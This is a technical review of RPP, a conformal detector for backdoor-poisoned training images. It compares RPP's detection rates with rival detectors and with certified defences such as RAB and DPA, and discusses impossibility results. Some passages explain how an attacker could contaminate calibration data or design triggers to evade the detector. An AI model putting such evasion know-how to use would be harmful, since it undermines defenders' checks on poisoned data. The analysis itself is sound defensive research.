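| 3 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 55% |
| 20 | 0% | 29% |

The danger depends on how much of the suspect data is poisoned. If 0.3% of the images are poisoned, a random set of 100 contains six or more poisoned images less than once in a million draws. If 10% are poisoned, the set contains ten on average, and RPP misses nearly half of the poisoned samples.

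Contamination of this kind makes a detector miss more attacks without raising more false alarms. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general form of this result for calibration sets with n₀ clean samples and n₁ outliers. In their setting a high score is suspicious, but the result carries over to RPP with the direction reversed. If F is the average share of calibration outliers that the threshold would not flag, the false-alarm rate is at most

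α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F).

This is below α whenever F is less than 1 − α. With 95 clean images, five poisoned ones and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.05% if the threshold would flag all five and 2.7% if it would flag half of them. These figures assume the defender rounds k down to 5, whereas RPP rounds it up to 6.

Bashari and colleagues also measured how much detection suffered in six experiments that used CIFAR-10 images as the normal data and images from other datasets as outliers. With 5% of the calibration set contaminated, the false-alarm rate averaged only 0.4%, against a target of 1%. The detector would have found almost twice as many outliers with a clean calibration set. The model's training data were contaminated at the same rate, so the experiments resemble RPP in that respect, although the outliers were not backdoor samples.

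#### When contamination causes false alarms

The false-positive rate (FPR) can rise if the extra calibration samples look less suspicious than clean ones. An attacker who could add images that are very sensitive to noise would raise the threshold, but would need many of them. If c of the 100 calibration images score higher than all the clean ones, the average FPR is 6/(101 − c), which is only 7.4% for c = 20. An average FPR of 30% would require about 80 such images. Accidental contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the high rates that Lin and colleagues report.

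An attacker who could choose which calibration images to replace would do more damage. Replacing c images keeps the sixth-lowest score between the original scores of ranks 6 − c and 6 + c. With c = 3, the average FPR could range from 3.0% to 8.9%. With c = 6 or more, the attacker could push the threshold below every poisoned sample's score, so none would be detected.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers a similar attacker for conformal methods that output a set of possible labels. It sets separate limits on how far the attacker can change the training data and the calibration data. A prediction set is reliable if no attack within those limits can remove a class from it or add one. RPP has no comparable guarantee for its threshold.

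*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) lists cases in which contamination can raise the false-alarm rate, including adversarial contamination, outliers that look more ordinary than normal data, and contamination of the data used to train the scoring model. RPP trains its preliminary model on poisoned data by design. This alone does not invalidate the FPR guarantee, because the rank argument holds for any model that treats clean calibration images and clean inspected images alike.

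For procedures that control the false discovery rate, the direction of the error also matters. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) studies how to select cases with a high value of some unknown quantity when the recorded values of the calibration cases contain errors. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, recorded values that were too low on average caused a severe loss of detections, while values that were too high on average produced too many false discoveries. Even errors that averaged zero reduced the number of detections by more than 20%.

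#### Cleaning the calibration set

Deleting the most suspicious calibration samples also removes some clean ones, which makes the remaining samples look less suspicious than clean data normally does. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the 5% of samples with the most suspicious scores from a set with 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%, against a target of 1%. CBD's option of discarding the largest calibration scores has the same weakness.

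They recommend having a person check the most suspicious calibration samples and delete only the true outliers. With 50 checks, this kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost detections. Their proof allows at most α(n + 1) checks, which is only five for RPP's usual calibration set of 100. In their experiments, the method still worked beyond that limit.

A defender who has verified only a few images could also test a larger batch before using it for calibration. In simulations from *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), the best tests almost always detected 30% contamination in a batch of 100, using only 20 calibration samples. If RPP's calibration set were 30% contaminated, it would flag only about 19% of other poisoned samples. But a batch can fail the test because its class proportions are different, and the simulations do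 not show whether a test would detect six poisoned images in 100.

How well a person can clean the set depends on the attack. If the attacker changed the labels, the person can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit" without noticing the trigger. Sleeper Agent and similar attacks leave the labels correct, so the person would have to notice the trigger.

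## How well the method detects poisoned samples in experiments

No valid theorem guarantees that RPP detects poisoned samples, so the case for it depends on how many it finds in practice. Lin and colleagues tested it on five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and the ten-class ImageNet10. On CIFAR-10, they also tested RPP and twelve other detectors against ten attacks. When the classes are equal in size, RPP does about as well as the best of the other detectors. When one class is far larger than the rest, RPP finds more of the poisoned samples on average than any other detector, but it misses many more than it does on balanced data.

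For the comparison on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used noise with σ = 1, a significance level of 0.05, 100 calibration images and three noisy copies of each image. They poisoned enough samples for each attack to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, so the poisoning rate may differ between attacks. Scoring an image took 0.016 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, or about 13.5 minutes for 50,000 images.

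Some of the attacks add a fixed pattern to the image, WaNet warps it slightly, and ISSBA gives each image a different trigger. Narcissus and Sleeper Agent leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. The "adaptive patch" and "adaptive blend" attacks are designed to keep poisoned samples from standing out in the network's internal features, which many detectors use to find them. The BadNets attack here uses a chessboard pattern instead of the original yellow Post-it note.

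### The rival detectors

Four of the rivals share RPP's basic idea that a trigger should hold the prediction steady when something else changes.

- STRIP overlays other images on the input and flags it if the predictions stay unusually consistent.
- SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predicted class stays the same.
- BBCaL applies random perturbations and measures how the model's behaviour changes.
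- IBD-PSC leaves the image alone and scales the network's parameters, again looking for predictions that do not change.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare the samples within a class. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the class's internal features vary most and flags the samples that lie furthest out along it. Activation clustering sorts the features into groups and treats unusual groups as suspect. TED tracks how a sample's position relative to other samples changes from layer to layer. The remaining five detectors use special training procedures or optimisation to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

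In the appendix, Lin and colleagues say that IBD-PSC detects backdoors from "maximum margin statistics". That description fits MM-BD, a different detector in their bibliography, rather than the parameter scaling named in IBD-PSC's title. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but it would be worth checking which method they ran, because IBD-PSC is RPP's closest competitor on unequal data.

### Results on CIFAR-10

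The table averages the published rates over all ten attacks. Each cell gives the true-positive rate (TPR) and then the false-positive rate (FPR), both in per cent. ρ is again the ratio of the largest class to the smallest.

| Detector | ρ = 1 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 94.9 / 9.1 | 71.3 / 13.2 | 59.2 / 13.0 |
| IBD-PSC | 91.3 / 9.9 | 62.7 / 19.2 | 43.2 / 24.2 |
| TED | 90.9 / 9.9 | 59.9 / 18.5 | 36.9 / 20.5 |
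| BBCaL | 89.0 / 12.4 | 53.7 / 27.3 | 34.5 / 30.4 |
| SCALE-UP | 79.3 / 21.2 | 53.4 / 28.8 | 24.7 / 24.7 |
| STRIP | 57.1 / 16.6 | 24.3 / 21.0 | 10.4 / 19.2 |
| Activation clustering | 65.6 / 11.3 | 14.8 / 2.3 | 0.1 / 1.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 65.4 / 8.3 | 24.0 / 7.6 | 4.8 / 3.0 |

On balanced data, RPP leads IBD-PSC and TED by only about four percentage points. At ρ = 200, it leads IBD-PSC by 16 points and raises about half as many false alarms. But RPP misses two in five poisoned samples at this setting, even though each of these attacks succeeds more than 90% of the time.

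The averages hide large differences between attacks, as these three examples show.

| ρ | Attack | RPP | IBD-PSC | TED | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BadNets | 98.5 / 5.9 | 99.4 / 4.5 | 100 / 2.9 | 100 / 19.3 |
| 1 | ISSBA | 94.6 / 7.7 | 98.6 / 8.7 | 93.6 / 12.5 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| 1 | Adaptive blend | 89.0 / 10.4 | 86.7 / 9.6 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 79.9 / 22.4 |
| 100 | BadNets | 100 / 9.2 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 76.9 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 |
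| 100 | ISSBA | 52.2 / 11.1 | 58.8 / 19.5 | 60.7 / 20.1 | 63.7 / 32.9 |
| 100 | Adaptive blend | 69.2 / 15.4 | 63.1 / 21.4 | 49.4 / 22.3 | 33.3 / 30.5 |
| 200 | BadNets | 83.3 / 14.3 | 51.7 / 17.8 | 46.7 / 12.6 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| 200 | ISSBA | 57.1 / 10.6 | 41.9 / 23.8 | 46.8 / 14.5 | 33.8 / 19.9 |
| 200 | Adaptive blend | 41.5 / 10.2 | 34.0 / 25.5 | 27.5 / 28.9 | 29.7 / 30.1 |

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rivals such as SCALE-UP and MSPC sometimes have a higher TPR, but say that this comes with far more false alarms. This is mostly right, but in four of the fifty combinations of attack and imbalance, a rival has both a higher TPR and a lower false positive rate. TED and IBD-PSC both beat RPP in this way for BadNets on balanced data (ρ = 1). IBD-PSC also does so for the Trojan attack at ρ = 1 and ρ = 2, and TED for the Blend attack at ρ = 2. From ρ = 10 upwards, no rival beats RPP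 on both rates, and at ρ = 200 RPP has the highest TPR for all ten attacks.

The comparison is less clear for ISSBA at ρ = 100, where TED detects 60.7% of the poisoned samples and RPP detects 52.2%, but TED also flags nearly twice as many clean ones. If RPP also flagged a random tenth of the samples it had passed, it would detect about 57% of the poisoned samples and flag about 20% of the clean ones, still slightly worse than TED. Raising RPP's threshold would presumably help more than flagging at random. Determining which detector is better here would require comparing their TPRs at the same FPR.

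RPP's own TPRs would also be lower if its threshold had flagged only the intended 6% or so of clean samples.

#### Why imbalance hurts RPP too

Imbalance does not make the backdoor itself less stable. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the share of triggered BadNets images that keep the target class under noise rises as the imbalance ρ grows. With σ = 1.5, the share is still 93.1% at ρ = 200.

Clean images probably become steadier as well, because the model favours the large class. That lowers the threshold, and RPP misses poisoned samples that noise affects even slightly. Lin and colleagues describe the moving threshold as a self-normalising property that preserves detection. It helps limit false alarms, but it can't restore the gap between clean and poisoned scores once that gap has mostly closed.

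### How fair the comparison is

Lin and colleagues do not mention tuning any of the competing methods for unequal classes. They attribute BBCaL's decline to calibration thresholds that stay fixed as the class distribution changes. RPP instead sets a new threshold for each new model, using that model's scores on clean images. The comparison therefore tests the noise score and recalibration together.

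An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that recalibration could matter a lot. SCALE-UP flagged every poisoned sample at ρ = 100, but also 84.3% of the clean ones. At ρ = 200 it flagged 0.1% of the poisoned samples and 0.2% of the clean ones. Such a large swing probably means that the threshold is in the wrong place, and the score might still separate poisoned from clean samples. The conformal rule works with any score, so one could use it to set every detector's threshold from the same 100 clean images and compare them again.

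Some competing methods would still perform poorly with better thresholds. Averaged over the attacks on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 200, SCALE-UP flagged poisoned and clean samples at the same rate, no better than choosing at random. STRIP flagged clean samples almost twice as often as poisoned ones.

The sharp drop in the class-based detectors' performance may also be partly due to the small share of poisoned samples in the target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, poisoned images make up about 3% of the target class in balanced CIFAR-10, but only about 0.3% of the large class at ρ = 200. Activation clustering would have trouble finding a group that small even if the other nine classes were full-sized. An experiment that kept this share constant could separate its effect from that of the class imbalance.

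### Other data and other models

Cutting nine classes to exactly the same size creates an artificial imbalance. To test a more natural one, Lin and colleagues ran six attacks on ten random classes from iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are far more common than others. They kept the original class proportions.

| Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.1% | 18.7% |
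| Blend | 82.2% | 17.2% |
| Trojan | 74.8% | 15.6% |
| SIG | 77.0% | 10.9% |
| ISSBA | 78.5% | 24.3% |
| WaNet | 87.1% | 12.8% |

These rates are fairly consistent across attacks and are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the near-perfect results on digits. The TPR is highest for WaNet, although CBD, which also relies on triggers surviving noise, could not detect that attack. The average FPR is 16.6%, about three times what the calibration rule should give. Lin and colleagues did not run the rival detectors on iNaturalist, so it is unclear whether RPP keeps its advantage there.

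The choice of network affects false alarms more than detection. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, VGG16, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB0 had TPRs between 77.8% and 99.9%. Their FPR averaged 22.5% over the five levels of imbalance, about three times the 7.2% for PreActResNet18, the network used in the main comparison.

Lin and colleagues also trained the preliminary model with logit adjustment, a standard correction that keeps a network from favouring large classes. It did not improve detection at ρ = 200, where the TPR was 83.0% with it and 83.3% without it, although it might have been expected to help if the model's bias towards the large class is what makes clean images steady. For ρ between 2 and 100, the TPR stayed above 96%, but the FPR rose to 20–26%, up from 3–9% in the main comparison. The correction was only partial, though, since the backdoor still worked on 94.3% of triggered images at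 ρ = 200.

Most experiments used the large class as the target. When the target was a small class instead, RPP's TPR on CIFAR-10 was at least 90.0% at every level of imbalance, and its FPR was at most 10.1%. For a target class of intermediate size, the TPR was at least 93.9% up to ρ = 100 but fell to 79.6% at ρ = 200.

### Sensitivity to the settings

A defender has to choose the noise level σ before knowing what the attack is. Lin and colleagues report that RPP's results vary by less than 20% when σ is within a suitable range.

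| Dataset | Suitable range of σ |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet10 | 0.1 to 2.0 |

The ranges are encouragingly wide, and all of them include σ = 1. But a variation approaching 20% is as large as RPP's lead over its closest rival at ρ = 200, and that lead comes from a single noise level. The whole comparison would be more informative at two or three values of σ.

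The number of noisy copies made little difference to the measured rates, so Lin and colleagues settled on three. With BadNets, they report a TPR above 95% for ρ up to 100 and above 85% at ρ = 200, with an FPR below 40%. On digits, a larger calibration set generally reduced the FPR.

Training the preliminary model for longer improved detection. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 200, the TPR rose from 72.2% after 20 epochs to 84.3% after 100. A defender can't check directly whether the model has learned a backdoor, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Longer training seems the safer choice, and it takes little time on small unequal datasets. Training on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 200 took 2.16 minutes.

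#### Trigger size

The experiment in Appendix C.17 with different trigger sizes on handwritten digits also covered other levels of imbalance. Lin and colleagues measured RPP's performance only where the attack success rate was above 50%.

With a norm of 4, the same trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.2% when the classes were balanced and 100% when the imbalance ratio ρ was 100. This supports the paper's claim that class imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant.

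| ρ | ASR, norm 6 | TPR, norm 6 | ASR, norm 8 | TPR, norm 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 73.1% | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 90.1% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the imbalance grows, RPP detects more of the poisoned samples on digits but fewer on CIFAR-10. The increase at a norm of 6 occurs because the model learns the trigger better on unequal data. At a norm of 8, the backdoor works well and RPP misses very few poisoned samples at every level of imbalance. Imbalance may reduce detection mainly when the images are hard to classify, since a network can still separate digits well from few examples, and clean digits then remain sensitive to noise.

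In the first row, with balanced classes and a norm of 6, the backdoor works about half the time, and RPP misses 27% of the poisoned samples. The main comparison leaves out cases like this because it requires an ASR above 90%.

### Attackers who know the defence

Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker knows how RPP works. One uses weaker triggers with more poisoned samples, and the other mixes correct and incorrect labels.

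| Attack | ρ = 1 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker triggers, TPR | 99.7% | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| Mixed labels, TPR | 90.0% | 61.8% | 59.7% |

At ρ = 200, the FPR was 23.0% for the weaker triggers and 26.4% for the mixed-label attack. Lin and colleagues conclude that RPP remains robust against the mixed-label attack and, more cautiously, that it often detects the weaker triggers. Both conclusions are fair for balanced data but overstate RPP's performance at ρ = 200.

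When 10% of the data is poisoned with weaker triggers, removing every sample that RPP flags at ρ = 200 would leave a dataset that is still about 7% poisoned, because the filter also removes many clean images. The experiments measure how many samples RPP flags, but none of them measure the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, so it is unknown whether a model trained on the remaining data would still learn the backdoor.

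The paper's explanation for the mixed-label result is also hard to follow. According to the paper, calibration on clean data filters out samples whose confidence fluctuates in unusual ways. But RPP flags the steadiest samples, so a poisoned sample with fluctuating confidence would score high and pass. The attack probably fails to hide more samples because most of the poisoned images still teach the model a stable trigger.

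Neither test included the other detectors, and both attacks used BadNets triggers. An attacker who knows about RPP could search for triggers that directly raise the RPP score, so these rates are better read as an upper limit on RPP's performance against such an attacker.

### Results that disagree

Some published results for the same setting do not match. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 200, the TPR is at least 90.4% in the section on certification performance, 83.3% in the comparison with other detectors, and 84.3% in the test of the preliminary model. For SVHN, the main text reports at least 98.8% at every level of imbalance, but an appendix that refers to the same figure gives 90.0% at ρ = 200.

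Chance could account for part of this. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the data contain only about 16 poisoned samples, so missing one more lowers the TPR by about six percentage points. Lin and colleagues report averages over several runs, but not the number of runs or the spread. With five runs, the standard error would be about four points, so even the gap between 83.3% and 90.4% could be due to chance. The same uncertainty applies to small differences between this method and other detectors at this level of imbalance.

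Other discrepancies look like editing errors. For a trigger of norm 6 at ρ = 1, 2 and 10, the text of Appendix C.17 gives TPRs of 70.6%, 89.9% and 87.4%, but its table gives 73.1%, 88.3% and 90.1%. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, RPP's two rates are 96.7% and 3.2% at both ρ = 2 and ρ = 10, which may be a coincidence or a copied entry.

The paper claims that triggers with a norm of 0.8 or more can reach an ASR above 95% on unequal digit data at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. But in Appendix C.17, a trigger with a norm of exactly 0.8 reached at most 36.0% at that rate, and the ASR passed 95% only at a norm of 4. The triggers behind the claim must have had norms much larger than 0.8. The main experiments with BadNets also specify only that the norm was at least 0.8, so their high detection rates may be little evidence of how well the method detects triggers near that limit.

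Searches in October 2026 found no independent replication of RPP's results. All of these figures, including those for the twelve competing methods, come from the group that developed RPP.

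## What the guarantee covers beside other certificates, and what no detector can promise

A company that distrusts its traffic-sign photographs can try to find and delete the poisoned ones, as RPP does, or keep them all and train in a way that limits the damage. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, but they cover different things, so a "certified" percentage for one method often has no equivalent for another.

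### Limiting what poisoned data can do to a prediction

RAB, the training method of Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image and trains a network on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise, and the networks then vote on each test image. Suppose the attacker has put a trigger δ on r training images. Suppose also that, averaged over the noise, the leading class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B. If

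‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

then removing the trigger from all r training images would not change the result of the vote, even for a test image that carries the trigger. This is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues divided by √r. The proof treats the whole training set as one long list of numbers, and r copies of the trigger change that list by √r · ‖δ‖.

The guarantee is that the vote matches the one from a training set without the triggers but with the attacker's labels. In the traffic-sign example, that training set would contain plain stop signs labelled "speed limit". Weber and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be vulnerable to attacks that only change labels.

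For CIFAR-10, RAB fine-tuned 1,000 networks on 0.1% of the training images (50 images), with σ = 0.2 and a trigger of size 0.1. On triggered images that had fooled an ordinarily trained network, the networks' vote was correct about 43% of the time, and both correct and certified about 24% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 60% to 57%. Removing suspicious samples by activation clustering and then training normally gave only 27% to 31% accuracy on the triggered images. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, activation clustering did better, with 45% to 54% compared with RAB's 30% to 39%.

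A trigger of size 0.1 is very faint. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, it changes each colour value by less than half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding to whole levels would erase it. The number of networks also limits what RAB can certify. If all 1,000 agree, p_A is at least 0.993 at the 99.9% confidence level that Weber and colleagues use, and the certificate requires √r · ‖δ‖ to be below 2.46σ. With σ = 0.2 and a trigger of size 0.1, the certificate covers at most 24 poisoned images.

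RAB uses the same noise level, σ, for every image. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too much noise for images near a decision boundary and too little for images far from one. Its method tunes σ for each image to enlarge the certified radius, then trains several networks with the tuned noise. The usual proof assumes a single σ, so it no longer applies when a nearby image might receive a different one. The method therefore stores each image's certified region and adjusts the regions so that no two overlap. The region for one image may then depend on which images the system has already processed.

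*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four separate limits on the attacker: the number of altered training samples, the change to each image, the change to each label, and the change to the test image. Each network trains on a random subsample with noise added to its images and labels. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The paper bounds the divergence between random training sets drawn from the clean data and from the poisoned data, which limits how far the networks' vote can shift.

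Subsampling helps because many subsamples contain no poison. If 16 of 5,225 images are poisoned, a random draw of 100 with replacement misses all of them 74% of the time. The framework can also cover false labels, which RAB does not. Its attacker can alter training samples but cannot add or delete any.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, uses no noise. It divides the training set into parts by a fixed rule, trains one network on each part and takes a vote. An added sample goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. With 50 parts, a vote of 40 to 10 withstands any 14 added samples and a unanimous vote withstands any 24, whatever the size of the trigger.

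Rose and Oprea also mention Sosnin and co-workers (2025), who certify training by gradient descent. Their approach builds on abstract interpretation, which tracks a set of possible values instead of a single one. It gives each network weight an interval that contains every value the weight could take under the permitted poisoning.

For a simplified example, suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 samples, caps every gradient entry between −1 and 1, and uses a step size of 0.1. Replacing one sample can then move a weight by at most 0.002 in the first step. That change also affects the gradients of the clean samples in later steps, so the intervals bounding the weights keep growing. If every network within the final intervals gives a test image the same class, no permitted attack can change that prediction. If the intervals are too wide to establish this, the calculation can't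 show whether an attack could change the prediction.

### Limiting false alarms

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, inspect the images that users submit to a finished model. Like RPP, their method takes its threshold from clean calibration images, but it adds a safety margin. With n calibration images, the share of calibration scores that the threshold leaves on the suspicious side is

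α − √(ln(2/β)/(2n)).

The false-positive rate (FPR) is then at most α for at least a fraction 1 − β of calibration sets. Lin and colleagues claim a limit for every calibration set in Theorem 5.4, but RPP's threshold has no such margin.

Because of this margin, only seven calibration scores may lie on the suspicious side when n = 1,000 and α = β = 0.05, whereas the exact Beta distribution would allow 39 with the same confidence. For the same α and β, the theorem requires at least 738 calibration images, while RPP usually uses 100.

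The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. A detector that gave each image a random score would stay within the limit on false alarms, but it would flag triggered images no more often than clean ones.

The table compares these certificates with those for CBD and RPP.

| Method | What the certificate concerns | Main assumptions | Cost | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
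| RAB | Prediction for one test image | Limit on √r · ‖δ‖ | 200 to 1,000 networks in the experiments | Larger triggers, false labels |
| Rose and Oprea's framework | Prediction for one test image | Four limits on the attacker's changes | Many networks, each trained on a noisy subsample | Changes beyond the limits, added or deleted samples |
| DPA | Prediction for one test image | Limit on the number of poisoned samples | One network per part | Attacks with more samples |
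| Bounds on gradient training | Weights that training can reach | Known training procedure, limits on poisoning | Interval calculations at every step | Attacks beyond the limits, predictions that wide intervals leave open |
| Xian and colleagues' detector | FPR on submitted images | Calibration images resemble future clean ones | One scoring pass over the calibration set | Triggers it misses |
| CBD | Alarm for a whole model | Trigger small and robust to noise | Up to 100 shadow models | Large or fragile triggers |
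| RPP | Average FPR on training samples | Clean scores exchangeable | One preliminary model | Poisoned samples it misses |

The entry for RPP leaves out Theorem 5.1 because its proof does not establish detection. It also leaves out the sufficient condition, (1 − p) + (1 − π) ≤ q for a threshold q, because nobody has measured how many samples satisfy it.

### Certified accuracy on unequal classes

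Lin and colleagues tested RAB and DPA on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose prediction is both correct and certified.

| ρ | RAB | DPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 38.8% | 26.6% |
| 100 | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| 200 | 15.7% | 14.8% |

RAB and DPA both do much worse as the imbalance grows. If the test set was the usual balanced one, a model that always predicted the large class would have a certified accuracy of 10%, since no permitted attack could change its prediction. At ρ = 200, RAB and DPA are only about five percentage points above that.

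The decline may have more to do with ordinary accuracy than with robustness. The RAB test used σ = 1, a trigger of size 0.1 and a poisoning rate of 2%. If the balanced set (ρ = 1) had all 50,000 images, 1,000 were poisoned, compared with only about 100 at ρ = 200. Since the certified trigger size depends on 1/√r, the limit at ρ = 200 would be about three times as large for the same vote. RAB's certified accuracy fell anyway, probably because its networks had too few examples of the small classes to recognise them. Accuracy without the certificate would help to separate the two effects, but Lin and colleagues do not report it.

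With 1,000 poisoned images and the confidence level Weber and colleagues use, 1,000 networks could certify triggers only up to size 0.078 even if they all agreed, so RAB could not have reached the 41.5% reported for balanced data with a trigger of size 0.1. Lin and colleagues may have trained on fewer images, as Weber and colleagues did, or used more networks, but they give neither number.

DPA has a more direct problem with small classes. Lin and colleagues used 50 parts and nine changed labels, so a certified prediction needs a lead of more than 18 votes. At ρ = 200, a small class has about 25 images. Spread at random, these land in about 20 of the parts, so the other 30 networks train without any example of the class and will hardly vote for it. DPA could then certify almost no correct predictions for the nine small classes, and its certified accuracy on a balanced test set would be about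 10% at most. The reported 14.8% is somewhat higher, so the set-up must have differed in some way. Using fewer parts would give each network more examples, but the vote would withstand fewer poisoned samples.

These percentages can't be compared with RPP's true-positive rate (TPR). A detector can find 90% of the poisoned samples and still leave enough for the backdoor to work, while RAB and DPA can protect a prediction without finding any.

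### Could detection and robust training cover every attack together?

Weber and colleagues suggest combining robust training with backdoor detection. A detector could catch strong triggers, which hold the prediction steady under noise, while robust training disables weak ones. This would cover every attack only if the detector were certain to catch each attack too large for the training certificate.

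Xiang and colleagues show that CBD's guarantee applies more readily to triggers that are small and robust to noise. RAB's certificate also applies more readily to small triggers, so neither can cover a trigger that is large enough. The yellow Post-it note on a stop sign is probably an example.

RPP looks like a better complement, because its sufficient condition doesn't limit the trigger's size. The combination would leave no gap only if every attack with √r · ‖δ‖ of at least 2.46σ satisfied (1 − p) + (1 − π) ≤ q for each poisoned sample. No theorem connects these two conditions, and a large trigger can still lose its effect under noise, as in the earlier counterexample to Theorem 5.1.

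The next table gives the largest trigger that RAB can certify when all 1,000 networks agree. The numbers of poisoned images match the poisoning rates in Lin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Largest trigger, σ = 0.2 | Largest trigger, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, ρ = 200 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.3%, ρ = 1 | 150 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10%, ρ = 200 | about 520 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
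| 10%, ρ = 1 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.035 |

In Lin and colleagues' test of triggers smaller than 0.8, RPP missed more than half of the poisoned samples at ρ = 200. RAB would not have covered most of that range either. With 10% of the images poisoned, it could have certified predictions only if the triggers were smaller than about 0.11, even with σ = 1, which is as large as the full range of pixel values.

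The two defences also use different networks. RPP measures trigger robustness in a preliminary model, which Lin and colleagues train without Gaussian noise. RAB trains its networks on noisy images, so they may recognise a trigger under noise when the preliminary model would not. A trigger could therefore be too fragile for RPP to detect but still work on RAB's voting networks.

Filtering first would still be useful. If RPP removed 95% of 150 poisoned images, about eight would remain, and the largest trigger that RAB could certify with σ = 1 would rise from 0.20 to 0.87. RAB's guarantee would not cover the remaining false labels. DPA covers false labels, and a unanimous vote among 50 networks withstands eight poisoned samples but not 150. But the 95% was measured on particular attacks, so the defender would have to assume that only eight remain. The filter would also delete clean images, and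 the certificate would protect only the predictions of a model trained without them.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

The TPR and FPR of any detector can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of poisoned and clean inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The bound holds because a detector's TPR and FPR are the probabilities that the poisoned and clean distributions give to the set of inputs it flags. If the two distributions are identical, every detector flags poisoned and clean inputs at the same rate.

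Xian and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot prove anything about detection power without some assumption about the backdoor data. This applies directly to RPP, because detection depends on the distance between the score distributions of clean and poisoned samples. An attacker who knows the scoring rule can try to make the two distributions more similar.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without knowledge of how the training data are structured, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of speed limit signs, some of which a town's road workers marked with yellow stickers. An attacker could supply the same photographs with the same labels. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. Khaddaj and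 colleagues then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derive a detection method with guarantees from that assumption.

RPP makes a similar assumption, that the trigger produces the steadiest predictions. Its clean calibration set provides extra information, which Khaddaj and colleagues' argument allows for, but 100 images provide little information about rare features. If 0.3% of clean photographs have the sticker, a calibration set of 100 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. RPP also uses only the calibration images' scores, so it could not determine that the sticker is harmless.

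In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a statistical test and prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take very few different values. This doesn't rule out detectors aimed at a particular kind of attack, such as one whose trigger survives Gaussian noise. The result is also relevant to RPP, because RPP's threat model lets attackers choose their triggers and labels.

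The best-known impossibility result mostly concerns an attacker who controls training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone who trains a model for a customer can use digital signatures to build in a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find this backdoor by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Changing an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature activates it. RPP's attacker does not control training, and an ordinary network would be unlikely to learn to verify signatures from a few poisoned images.

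The result applies to CBD, which allows the attacker to control training and examines the model only through its outputs, but it does not contradict CBD's theorem. If the backdoor is undetectable, CBD must raise an alarm about as often for the backdoored model as for the clean one. So unless the clean model would also have set off the alarm, the backdoor must fail CBD's detectability condition, for example because noise destroys the signature.

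### What RPP leaves out

Lin and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes because these are difficult to detect even without a guarantee. The sufficient condition does not require this exclusion, since it concerns one sample with its own trigger and target class and would therefore apply to each poisoned sample separately. However, we lack evidence that ordinary networks learn several triggers firmly enough to satisfy it.

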